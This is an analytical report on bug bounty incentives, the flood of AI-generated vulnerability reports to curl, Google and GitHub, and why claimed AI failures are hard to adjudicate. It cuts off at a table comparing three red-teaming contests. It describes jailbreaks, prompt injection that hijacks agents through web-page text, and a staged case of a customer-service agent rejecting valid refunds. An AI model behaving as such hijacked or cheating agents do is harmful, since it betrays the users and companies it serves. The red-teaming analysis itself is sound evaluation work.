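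Finders may respond to bounties more strongly than Sridhar and Ng estimated. The study could not account for severity or for how much of a company's software was open to testing, and Sridhar and Ng think omitting severity made finders look less responsive than they are. They also tried to correct for reverse causation in resolution times and new programmes, but not in the bounty itself. A company whose flaws are hard to find may raise its bounty because it receives few reports, and high bounties would then coincide with few reports even if finders cared a great deal about money.

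HackerOne's programme managers told the researchers that beginners are the least sensitive to price and the best finders the most sensitive, which fits what happened at Google. If the managers are right, a higher bounty should bring in few extra weak reports from beginners, and a lower one should deter few of them. But the managers were describing a period when even a poor report took some effort to write. A person who can generate reports for a dollar each may behave differently from a beginner hoping to build a reputation. The study also counts only valid reports, so it can't show how price affects the number of invalid ones.

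### Why finders move to new programmes

Finders compare a bounty with what they could earn elsewhere. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, examined dated payments up to February 2016 from 35 public HackerOne programmes that disclosed their rewards. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch and then declined in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. When a programme's age increases tenfold, its discovery rate falls to about 40% of what it was.

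Maillart and colleagues explain this with a model in which each flaw found in a programme multiplies the chance of finding another by β, which is below 1, and the reward for the next one by Λ, which may be above 1. The expected payoff therefore changes by a factor of β × Λ. With illustrative values of 0.8 and 1.1, it falls by 12% at each step even though the reward grows by 10%. They found that the chances did fall faster than rewards rose, so it made sense for finders to switch to a newly launched programme. Not every programme followed this pattern. Twitter's received flaws at an almost constant rate, and the busiest period for VKontakte, a Russian social network, came months after launch.

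This decline can raise the invalid share without any change in how finders behave. If a programme receives 40 valid and 40 invalid reports a month soon after launch, and the valid ones later fall to 16 while the invalid ones stay at 40, the invalid share rises from 50% to 71%. Bounty payments on HackerOne also tend to rise as programmes age. An older programme could therefore have both high rewards and a high invalid share, and someone comparing programmes could wrongly conclude that the rewards had caused the invalid reports. Maillart and colleagues counted only rewarded discoveries, so they did not test whether invalid reports decline more slowly than valid ones.

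Sridhar and Ng agree that a programme's age matters. Programmes at the 75th percentile for age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large gap when the median is four. But they found no statistically significant effect of new programmes on existing ones. They argue that earlier work may have mixed up cause and effect, since companies might have joined the platform because reports were plentiful. Their data also include private programmes, whose invited finders may be less inclined to leave. The disagreement matters for judging Google's results, because a finder who switches from one company's programme to another's raises the second's count without finding more flaws overall. Wang and colleagues could not track their newcomers' earlier work elsewhere.

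A payer has a further reason to hesitate before raising rewards, even when every report is valid. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, models a company competing with a group of hackers to find the same flaw. The more effort one of them makes relative to the others, the more likely that one is to find it first. The company can fix the flaw if its own staff find it, and it pays a bounty if a hacker reports it. A hacker who can make more by exploiting the flaw will attack instead, so the bounty works partly by persuading potential attackers to cooperate.

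In the model, a company should sometimes lower its reward as the number of cooperative hackers grows, contrary to the usual view that a larger crowd calls for a larger prize. Policies that reduce duplicate reports can also leave the company worse off. The researchers did not test these mathematical results against report data, and their model assumes that submitting a report is free and that every report is valid. Still, the model shows that a company might rationally refuse to raise its bounty for reasons unrelated to report quality.

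### Why reviewers reject reports

None of these studies examines what is wrong with the rejected reports. Zheng and colleagues did look at the reasons, using 9,942 reports that 316 HackerOne programmes had made public. Of these, 1,400 were invalid, or 14%. The researchers drew up a list of 15 reasons for rejection from reports of information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in the collection, in which a system reveals data it should keep private. The reasons can be grouped by what they most readily suggest about the finder, although the grouping involves some judgement:

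| What the reason suggests | Reviewers' reasons |
|---|---|
| Invention, or a complete failure to check | False positive or unreproducible problem; no valid issue demonstrated; spam |
| Inflation, or an honest overestimate | Impact too low; harmless file paths; public version numbers; user data that isn't sensitive |
| Carelessness | Public files mistaken for secret ones; test credentials; normal behaviour of a tool or protocol |
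| Unclear or disputed scope | Outside the rules; a third party's problem; a deliberate design choice; special cases such as debug modes |
| None of these | Duplicate |

Only three of the 15 reasons could easily apply to invented problems, and all three also apply to reports from people who invented nothing. A finder whose problem can't be reproduced may have made it up, or may have seen a brief fault that was gone by the time anyone looked. Four reasons could apply to exaggerated reports, but a beginner who mistakes a version number for a serious leak will submit the same report as someone who knows better and hopes for a bounty.

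One example looks more deliberate. In 2018 a finder filed a report, listed as critical, titled "HTTP PUT method enabled", about a setting that can let outsiders place files on a server. Reviewers closed it as spam because it reused a demonstration from an earlier public report. Copied evidence is hard to explain as a testing error, though the finder might have believed the new target had the same problem.

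Zheng and colleagues don't say how many reports were rejected for each reason, so the three reasons that could involve invention might account for most rejections or hardly any. Information disclosure accounts for only 9.4% of the collection, and other kinds of flaw would probably produce a different list of reasons.

The 14% figure comes from public reports, which are a selected sample. People tend to publish reports that reflect well on them, and finders gain little by publicizing a rejection. Fabricated reports may be especially unlikely to appear. The platform figures of 25% to 54% are older, but they covered all submissions and so are a better guide to what reviewers had to read.

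Reviewers also influence the share of reports judged invalid. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of public reports with nearly the same text but different outcomes. The finder with the higher HackerOne reputation got the better result in 155 pairs, the finder with the lower reputation did in about 66, and the two had equal reputations in the rest. In one pair, both finders reported that a website could be hidden inside another page to trick users into clicking on it. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem for a finder with 8,342 reputation points, while Kubernetes, an open-source project, rejected the report of a finder with 44.

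This could be favouritism, but the two targets were different, and Kubernetes' reviewers said that nothing sensitive could happen on their target. Experienced finders may also attach better videos or screenshots, which the text comparison did not include. Still, if reviewers give well-known finders the benefit of the doubt, a programme that attracts many newcomers will record more invalid reports even when their work is just as good.

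### Separating bad reports from dishonest ones

Google could learn more from records it probably already has. Its 2024 increase left rewards for the least important targets unchanged. If rejected reports rose sharply for Tier 0 targets but stayed level for those with unchanged rewards, the higher rewards would be the most likely cause. Google could then check who filed the rejected reports. A surge from first-time finders would suggest that higher rewards attract less accurate people, while a surge from established finders would suggest that they had stopped checking their work.

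Neither pattern would prove that anyone had lied, since programmes rarely record what a finder knew. HackerOne's penalties come closest to grading blame. A finder loses ten reputation points for spam, five for a report marked "Not Applicable" and none for one marked "Informative". But a reviewer can mark a report as spam because it is incomprehensible as well as because it is dishonest. The 54% of HackerOne reports that were invalid before 2015 could therefore include many fabrications or almost none.

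## What happened when machine-written reports arrived and rewards were withdrawn

The maintainers of curl paid bounties for vulnerability reports from April 2019 to 31 January 2026, then stopped paying but kept accepting reports. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on what finders do when payment stops. Finders received more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has described nearly every stage in public. His posts are one person's account, but they include counts. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, so the maintainers feel obliged to look into every claimed flaw.

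### How the confirmed rate collapsed

For more than five years the bounty worked well. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*, from late 2024, covers 477 reports. The maintainers had confirmed 73 (15.4%) as vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs with no effect on security. Nearly all the rest, 311, described no bug. Rewards ran from about $500 for a low-severity flaw to almost $5,000 for a high-severity one. This attracted people who ran a scanner and hoped to get lucky, but the maintainers could usually dismiss the worst reports in a few minutes.

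curl's maintainers also had no financial reason to reject good claims. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, had been paying the bounties for several years, and it gave curl 20% of the money for each one. The project therefore earned a little whenever the maintainers accepted a report.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) reported that about two reports were arriving each week in July 2025, and that only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine. He classed about 20% of the year's reports as "AI slop", meaning obviously machine-written reports of little or no value. About 6% of the remaining reports were genuine, still far below the earlier 15%, so AI slop alone can't explain the fall. He also complained of "human slop", though he suspected that much of it involved AI. Later that year he put the volume at three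 or four reports a week.

Finders kept reporting real flaws at about the same pace as before. The bounty's total of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 73 in late 2024 to 87 at the end of January 2026, about one a month. The share of reports that were confirmed fell because finders sent many more invalid ones.

When he announced the end of the bounty, Stenberg also accused some finders of bad faith. He wrote that they twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and went to "extreme efforts to argue and insist" on it, but rarely helped to write a fix. He was describing inflated and prolonged claims, and he had handled hundreds of reports, but he called this a feeling and gave no count. Finders had also overrated their discoveries in the good years. In his 2024 post, he described it as normal for a finder to rate a flaw several degrees worse than the maintainers did. In July 2025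 he thought that many people sending slop sincerely believed they were helping.

Some of the arguing was about reputation points. Finders who had lost the argument about the flaw itself sometimes pressed for the label "Informative", which doesn't reduce their points, instead of "Not Applicable".

### Why a polished false report costs so much

Language models make reports easier to file and weak claims harder to dismiss. On 28 December 2023, a finder with a decent HackerOne reputation reported a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the overflow. He asked the finder where it was, got a series of confused answers, and closed the report that afternoon because no overflow existed. The finder couldn't have earned a reward, because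 the code was experimental and the bounty didn't cover it.

Each report to curl took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled work in total. Some of those people had only about three hours a week for curl. Twelve reports arrived on HackerOne in the week before the 20 December 2025 edition of Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week*, and the maintainers confirmed none of them. At the lowest estimate, those twelve took 18 hours. The 27 December edition mentioned a single report of 736 lines.

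Proposed changes to curl's code caused much less trouble, because about 200 automated jobs test each one before a person needs to look at it. Vulnerability reports are harder to triage automatically. A program can run a finder's demonstration and detect whether something breaks, but it can't as easily determine whether the fault endangers anyone.

In November 2026, a free Anthropic scanning service that the curl project had enrolled in sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a script to reproduce it. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. An automated check that passed every report of a real fault would have removed only these last four, leaving people to find the five vulnerabilities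 among the remaining 41 reports.

### After the money stopped

Stenberg said the rewards were ended to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". But the maintainers also moved reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code, at the same time. Reports dropped sharply. In *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, Stenberg thought it was too early to draw conclusions, since the change of platform might account for the drop, and some slop had already reached the new inbox.

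GitHub's reporting system disappointed the maintainers, partly because they could not publish invalid reports or discuss a report privately among themselves. On 1 March they returned to HackerOne but still paid no rewards. Within weeks they were receiving more reports than ever, about one every 20 hours according to *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were confirmed.

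| Period | Rewards | Platform | Reports | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 2 to 4 a week | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Sharply lower | No figure |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 8 a week | 15–16% |

Almost every report now involved AI, but few were made up. Stenberg noted in a post about rewriting curl in another language that the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. The bounty had produced only slightly more in almost seven years. In 2025 he had worried that dropping the rewards would drive away skilled professionals. Some may have left, but the total is no evidence of it. An Anthropic employee using the company's scanner found the worst flaw of the year, which was also the first that curl had rated High since 2023.

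The good reports exhausted the maintainers, just as the bad ones had. In May 2026, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July, and on 26 October it began asking finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that outsiders could share the work.

The workload also gave the maintainers a reason to reject claims. In the autumn they raised the standard for a low-severity vulnerability, and Stenberg wrote that he intended to turn down more reports of problems that would never hurt a real user. He has good reason to, since security teams around the world have to work on updates for every new CVE number, and many AI-generated reports rely on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. But an adjudicator who was merely tired of the workload would reject the same reports. Anyone can read the public assessments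 and object to them, which offers some protection. The higher standard also makes the 11% confirmed rate for Anthropic's batch hard to compare with the 15–16% of the spring.

Finders went on contesting verdicts after the rewards ended. In December 2025 one reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address whose hostname began with a dot, which the internet's standard address system doesn't allow. The maintainers fixed the bug but declined to issue a CVE. On 10 February 2026, ten days after the bounty ended, they learned that the finder had taken the case to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *a CVE dispute* that MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times and got much the same answer each time. It ruled for curl on 24 June, 134 days after the dispute began. The finder may have wanted credit, or may have believed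 that the flaw was serious.

### Whether money caused the flood

Stenberg suspected that money explained much of the flood, and the drop in February fits that view. But a comparison he obtained from HackerOne suggests that money alone wasn't enough. Over the last year of the bounty, reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to other open-source projects that paid, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or declined slightly. Stenberg couldn't explain why curl was different. Its fame may have mattered, or its being written in C, a language notorious for memory errors. About half of the 21 slop reports that Stenberg listed in July 2025 alleged such errors, though Ruby's main interpreter is also written in C.

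The return to HackerOne makes the February drop weaker evidence that ending rewards reduced reports. Between February and March, the maintainers changed the platform but left the reward at zero, and reports surged. The move to GitHub may therefore have caused much of the earlier drop, perhaps because habitual HackerOne users didn't follow. Rewards evidently weren't necessary to keep the volume high, since curl, back on HackerOne, received about twice as many reports without them as it had with them.

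Better tools are the most likely reason for the growth. In May 2025 Stenberg complained that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025 reports that finders had used AI tools to discover all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The bounty was still running then, so the improvement began before the rewards ended.

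Two batches of findings from outside the bounty suggest how much the tools then improved. In *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025, Stenberg wrote that the maintainers had worked through 809 possible issues from the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle, and that about 15% were real problems. In Anthropic's batch a year later, 41 of 45 were real. The tools improved less than these figures suggest if Anthropic filtered its findings more strictly before sending them. But when a reader asked Stenberg, who posts as bagder, what had changed between the slop and the good reports, he credited the tools.

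Contacts at 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same rise when Stenberg asked in April 2026. His poll was informal, and people who had noticed a rise were probably more likely to reply. But one of the projects was Ruby, where reports had stayed flat through 2025 even though it paid rewards. New tools explain a jump in the spring of 2026 more easily than existing rewards do.

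Withdrawing the money could still have driven away bad reports while better tools brought in good ones. Stenberg's figures allow a rough check. The estimates below set the 2025 volume at half that of April 2026, with confirmed rates of 5% for 2025 and 15.5% for April 2026. For ordinary bugs, they use the 2024 share of 19.4% and Stenberg's average of 43% for most of 2026.

| Reports per week | 2025, with rewards | April 2026, without |
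|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary bugs | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Neither | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Total | 4.2 | 8.4 |

On these estimates, the confirmed rate recovered because good reports multiplied, while the number of reports that described no real problem stayed about the same. That number may have fallen slightly, since the "neither" figure for 2025 could be as high as 4.0 if fewer of that year's reports described ordinary bugs. The contents of these reports did change. Stenberg says hallucinated reports have practically vanished, and in *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026 he described several recent reports as cases of unclear documentation. This change is consistent with less dishonesty after the rewards ended, but also with the same finders using tools that make things up less often.

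Node.js could provide a cleaner test because it lost its rewards without changing platform. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty in 2026 because AI-assisted research was producing findings faster than open-source projects could fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that Node.js then stopped paying but continued to take reports through HackerOne. The project's monthly counts of valid and invalid reports would therefore separate the effect of money from that of the platform. Better tools would still complicate the result, so the comparison would also need a project that kept paying.

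### Google's pause and GitHub's split

Google kept paying for reports on its open-source software while the tools improved. Its programme began in August 2022, covers projects such as the Go programming language, and offered rewards of $100 to $31,337. In March 2026 Google complained of AI-generated reports that contained hallucinations or described bugs with little effect on security, and began to demand stronger proof, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). From 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

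Google and curl may have been receiving similar reports that autumn, despite how differently Google and Stenberg described them. Google paid for reports and curl didn't, but the contrast doesn't necessarily show that rewards attract rubbish. About 15–16% of the reports to curl were confirmed as vulnerabilities, and a payer that counted the rest as invalid could fairly call them the vast majority. Stenberg calls the reports high quality because many of them identify real bugs. Google gave no counts, so outsiders can't tell how many of its invalid reports were fabrications and how many were harmless bugs.

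Closing a programme also saves the payer money, but Google left finders several routes. It still accepts reports about the open-source supply chain, such as flaws in how a project builds and publishes its code (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It may also accept some product reports through its Cloud programme. It directs finders to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to the code. Maintainers can test a patch more easily than they can judge a claim of danger. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

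GitHub kept its bounty but divided finders by their record. From 27 July 2026 it has run a public programme and an invitation-only "VIP" one, with these rewards:

| Severity | Public | VIP |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's new public rates are at most half the old ones at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A finder qualifies for the VIP programme with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low findings. GitHub's announcement (2026) summed up the aim as "You earn more by submitting better."

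Judging by curl's experience, the lower public rewards won't reduce the number of reports much. Even a $250 reward covers a filing cost of $5 if the report has a 2% chance of acceptance. A limit on submissions should do more. Finders whose record on HackerOne falls below a set standard now get up to four initial reports to prove themselves, so each careless report uses up one of those chances. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) describes a similar measure at Apple, which since June has limited how many reports each finder may have open at once.

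GitHub's split also makes every severity rating matter more. A public finder who gets a flaw rated High instead of Medium earns $3,000 more, and needs only two High ratings, rather than four Medium ones, to reach the VIP programme, which pays three to four times as much. That strengthens the temptation to exaggerate, and to argue when GitHub disagrees. GitHub saves the same $3,000 by rating the flaw Medium, and delays having to pay that finder VIP rates.

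## Why a claimed AI failure is hard to settle

Many software bugs have a decisive test. If a finder claims that a certain file makes a program write past the end of its memory, the maintainer can open the file in the program while a tool monitors memory and see whether it does. The same file and program version nearly always give the same result, so this test settles whether the bug exists. The two sides may still argue about how dangerous it is, as finders did with curl's maintainers.

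Some AI failures are fairly easy to verify. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent send a private file to a stranger, investigators can check whether the file was sent. But a finder who claims that a model gave dangerous advice or deceived its user usually has only a transcript. Even a genuine transcript can leave doubt about how often the model behaves that way, whether any rule forbids it, whether the finder set up the situation to produce it, and whether the output is harmful.

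### One bad output in 300

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and dangerous instructions on the next. If a prompt fails on 1% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. If a finder makes 300 attempts, gets one bad output and submits only that transcript, the transcript is real but misleads the payer, because a prompt that fails every time would produce the same one. Rarer failures take more runs to find. The number needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, or about 3,000 runs for a failure rate of 0.1%.

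The payer's own check can mislead too. An employee who runs ten more trials of a prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and may conclude that the finder made the failure up. Yet a 1% failure rate can matter a great deal, because a model that gets 100,000 similar requests a day would fail about 1,000 times. The two sides should be arguing about the rate, which they can barely estimate from a single transcript.

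A full log of every attempt, including the refusals, lets the payer estimate how often the model fails. For example, three failures in 300 runs give an estimated rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A finder could delete refusals from a log on a private computer, so a log that the payer or platform records is better evidence.

The adjudicator can also run the submitted prompt a fixed number of times, without relying on the finder's log. In 20 reruns, a prompt with a 1% failure rate will produce no failures about 82% of the time, and three or more about 0.1% of the time. A prompt with a 60% failure rate will produce about 12. Reruns also catch a finder who tried 300 different prompts once each. If each has a 1% failure rate, about three will fail and look like discoveries until someone reruns them.

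This problem arose in a contest. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of expert knowledge built with a $500,000 prize pool for questions that leading models got wrong. Models later answered some of the selected questions correctly by chance.

### No published rule to break

Suppose a bank's chatbot writes a poem mocking the bank. The poem is a flaw if the bank has said that the chatbot should discuss only customers' accounts. But if the bank hasn't said what the chatbot should do, the bank and the person who reported the poem can each make up a standard afterwards, and neither can prove the other wrong.

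Many companies have said nothing. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the bounty and disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities at all. They classed 46 vendors as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive, meaning that the vendor either refused AI reports or had no channel for them. Where policies did name a type of AI problem, they treated some types much more consistently than others:

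| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Extracting the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors agree most about problems that resemble ordinary security bugs, where someone can check whether data leaked or a user got past a control, and least about output that a person has to judge.

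The vendors' reasons for excluding AI problems match the doubts that remain after reading a transcript. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said such problems were hard to reproduce (Meta's wording was "cannot consistently be reproduced"). All three can be good reasons, but a vendor that has never published what it expects can call almost any output expected behaviour, and a narrow scope also saves it money.

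A finder can't learn much from a policy that doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had such a policy, yet it had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code. Another 49 vendors with such policies hosted them on platforms whose report forms list AI categories. A finder could pick "prompt injection" from the menu and reasonably expect payment from a company that had never agreed to pay for it.

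Written rules also leave gaps. Priceline told finders it reviews AI vulnerabilities "on a case-by-case basis", and Longpre and colleagues found that more than one of OpenAI's reporting channels may cover the same kind of problem. The rules change often, too. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. They listed OpenAI among vendors that took AI complaints only through an unpaid side channel, but OpenAI has since opened its safety bounty. A finder may therefore test under one set of rules and report under another, unless the payer dates its rules and says which version applies.

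### Found failures and staged ones

A finder can also build a scenario in which misbehaviour is nearly certain. Suppose the finder reports that a customer-service agent cheats customers. In the test, the finder tells the agent that the company will collapse if it pays one more refund, and the only tool the agent has is one that sends a rejection letter. The agent rejects a valid claim in 19 of 20 runs. The failure is frequent, and the company's policy plainly requires the agent to honour valid claims, but the agent had no way to approve the refund.

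Changing one part of the scenario at a time would show what caused the rejections. If the agent stops rejecting valid claims once it has a tool for approving them, the finder staged the failure, knowingly or not. If it keeps rejecting them, the adjudicator can remove the warning about collapse. If the rejections then stop, the flaw is real but depends on the warning, which matters only if a real company might write something similar. If they continue, the flaw could affect ordinary customers.

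The adjudicator would also want to know whether the failure survives rewording, whether the instructions called for the bad behaviour, and how many other scenarios the finder tried and discarded. A finder who built 50 scenarios and reported only the worst has selected the evidence, even if the model fails in that scenario on every run.

Whether a prompt is contrived matters less when the claim is about an attack. An attacker can paste in a universal jailbreak that no ordinary user would type by accident, so being artificial is not a good reason to dismiss one that works. It matters more whether a real attacker could control the same inputs. A finder who hijacks an agent with text on a public web page has stronger evidence of a real vulnerability than one who had to rewrite the developer's instructions.

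Testing a second model can help show how general a failure is. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues rewarded crowdworkers for finding questions about pictures that one model got wrong. That model scored about 10% on the resulting test questions. A copy with the same design but a different random starting point scored 27%, compared with 71% on ordinary questions. Some failures therefore seem to have been specific to one copy, but most carried over. The 27% may overstate the difference between the two models, because giving the most common answer for each type of question, without looking at the picture, scored just as well.

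In a bounty, this test shows how widely a flaw applies, not whether it is real, because a flaw found only in the deployed model still affects everyone who uses that model.

### Judges who disagree about harm

Even if both sides agree on the rate, the rules and the set-up, someone must decide whether the attack succeeded. Researchers often measure how far judges agree with a statistic called kappa:

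κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance.

Recent jailbreak studies report quite different levels of agreement between human judges. In *JailMeter* (2026), three people judged whether each of 100 responses gave a complete, clear and on-topic answer to a malicious question, and their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.86. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 for whether a conversation contained any violation. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed on 76% of 288 outputs, so the verdict on roughly one output in four depended on which of them judged it. That level of agreement would be a kappa of about 0.52 if each had called half of the outputs harmful.

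The studies used different material, so the wording of the criterion may not explain the whole gap. But people agree more easily on whether a response answers a question than on whether it is harmful. OpenAI's biology challenge takes advantage of this by using five preset questions. The drawback is that a response containing the most dangerous half of an answer may not count as a success.

Severity is harder to settle than whether a violation occurred. *ATTCK-R* describes the boundary between mild and severe violations as "inherently subjective", even among experts, and measures agreement only on the yes-or-no verdict. A bounty that pays by severity has to make that judgement. If a reward grid like Microsoft's were applied to harmful content, the largest payments would depend on the judgement on which people agree least.

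AI judges are cheaper, but their errors can favour either side. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared several with a human consensus. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small safety classifier, matched the consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors were safe responses counted as successful attacks. A stricter classifier, ShieldGemma-9B, missed ten responses that people had judged to be successful attacks. A payer could therefore reduce the number of successful claims by choosing a stricter judge, without interfering in any individual case.

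The choice of judge also affects accuracy. *ATTCK-R* compared three AI judges by F1 score, which combines the share of reported violations that were real with the share of real violations the judge caught. The best judge scored 86%, and the other two scored 66% and 62%. Many of the judges in these studies are small or dated, and stronger models may do better.

High overall agreement between graders can hide frequent disagreement on disputed cases. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had an AI grader judge each response five times, and one person labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. When the five verdicts were unanimous, the person agreed with the grader on 79% of a sample of 80. When they were split, agreement fell to 56%, no better than chance. The person counted 494 successful attacks, while the grader counted 402. With only one human judge, the study can't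 show who was right, but it suggests that a split verdict is a good reason to send a report to several people.

Agreeing with people more often doesn't make an AI judge right, either. In the study with two human judges, GPT-5-mini agreed with each of them on 81–82% of outputs, more often than they agreed with each other. It may have been a good stand-in for a typical person, but when the judges disagreed, its siding with one of them didn't show which was right.

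### How many paid claims other people confirmed

Before AI developers paid bounties for red teaming, researchers paid crowdworkers to fool models and asked other people to check the results. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a target label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither). The writer had to compose a statement that fit the label, given the passage. If the model chose a different label, two other people checked the statement, and a third broke any tie. Writers earned a bonus only when the checkers confirmed that the model was wrong.

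The checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Sheng and colleagues used a similar check on their picture questions and confirmed 28,522 of 33,074 claimed errors, or 86%. The table breaks these results down, with all percentages except the share confirmed taken from the total number of statements or questions submitted:

| Collection | Apparent model errors | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed | Unconfirmed errors |
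|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, round 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 11.4% |
| Nie and colleagues, round 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 8.5% |
| Nie and colleagues, round 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% | 8.9% |
| Sheng and colleagues | 43.7% | 37.7% | 86% | 6.0% |

Unconfirmed errors varied much less than confirmed ones. The picture model failed so often that genuine errors far outnumbered mistaken claims. In the text task, Nie and colleagues used stronger models after the first round, so genuine errors became rarer and mistaken claims made up a larger share of all claimed errors. The share of claims that are confirmed can fall in the same way as a bounty programme ages.

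Some of the unconfirmed errors were probably honest mistakes, but the payment scheme also allowed carelessness. A writer's task ended as soon as the model's label differed from the target, so a writer whose statement didn't fit the target could finish early and still collect the standard rate, losing only the bonus. *Models in the Loop* (2021) also paid a bonus for each validated example, but admitted only workers with an approval rate above 98% on at least 1,000 earlier tasks.

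Automatic checks for whether a model failed have also made mistakes. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a platform for collecting examples meant to fool a model. For some tasks, the platform compared the words in the model's answer with those in the writer's and counted the model as fooled if too few matched. According to *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), three trained linguists who later used the platform found that this check sometimes missed real failures and sometimes credited failures that they rejected. *Dynabench* acknowledges that it is harder to establish whether a model was fooled when it writes freely, as chatbots and agents do.

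Rewarding people for questions that models get wrong also selects for questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question to a contest in good faith, and 50 of the reference answers are wrong. If models miss 10% of the 950 sound questions, 95 of them qualify. If models are marked wrong on 95% of the 50 faulty ones, about 48 more qualify. About a third of the qualifying questions are then faulty, compared with one in twenty of those submitted.

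A model can be marked wrong because the reference answer is flawed, which may have happened with Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, which judged about 29% of the answers in those subjects wrong or misleading. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers hadn't required a full accuracy check. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% in those subjects if one dissenting expert counts as disagreement. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions. Another question, about metal fatigue, assumed a limit of ten million cycles, though one million is equally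 standard, so a model could reason correctly and still lose the mark.

The largest review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the questions where it corrected the wording or answer, not just the explanation, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, so many of the model's apparent failures had been faults in the questions or the answer key. A contestant could have exploited the selection rule by deliberately submitting a plausible wrong answer, but the audits can't distinguish that from an honest mistake.

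## What three paid AI contests recorded

Organisers who pay people to make AI systems fail rarely publish how they judged the claims. Three events are exceptions. Generative Red Team 2 took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran its Agent Red-Teaming Challenge in March and April 2025. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, ran its Misalignment Bounty in August and September 2025.

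| | Generative Red Team 2 | Misalignment Bounty | Agent Red-Teaming Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two days | Five weeks | One month |
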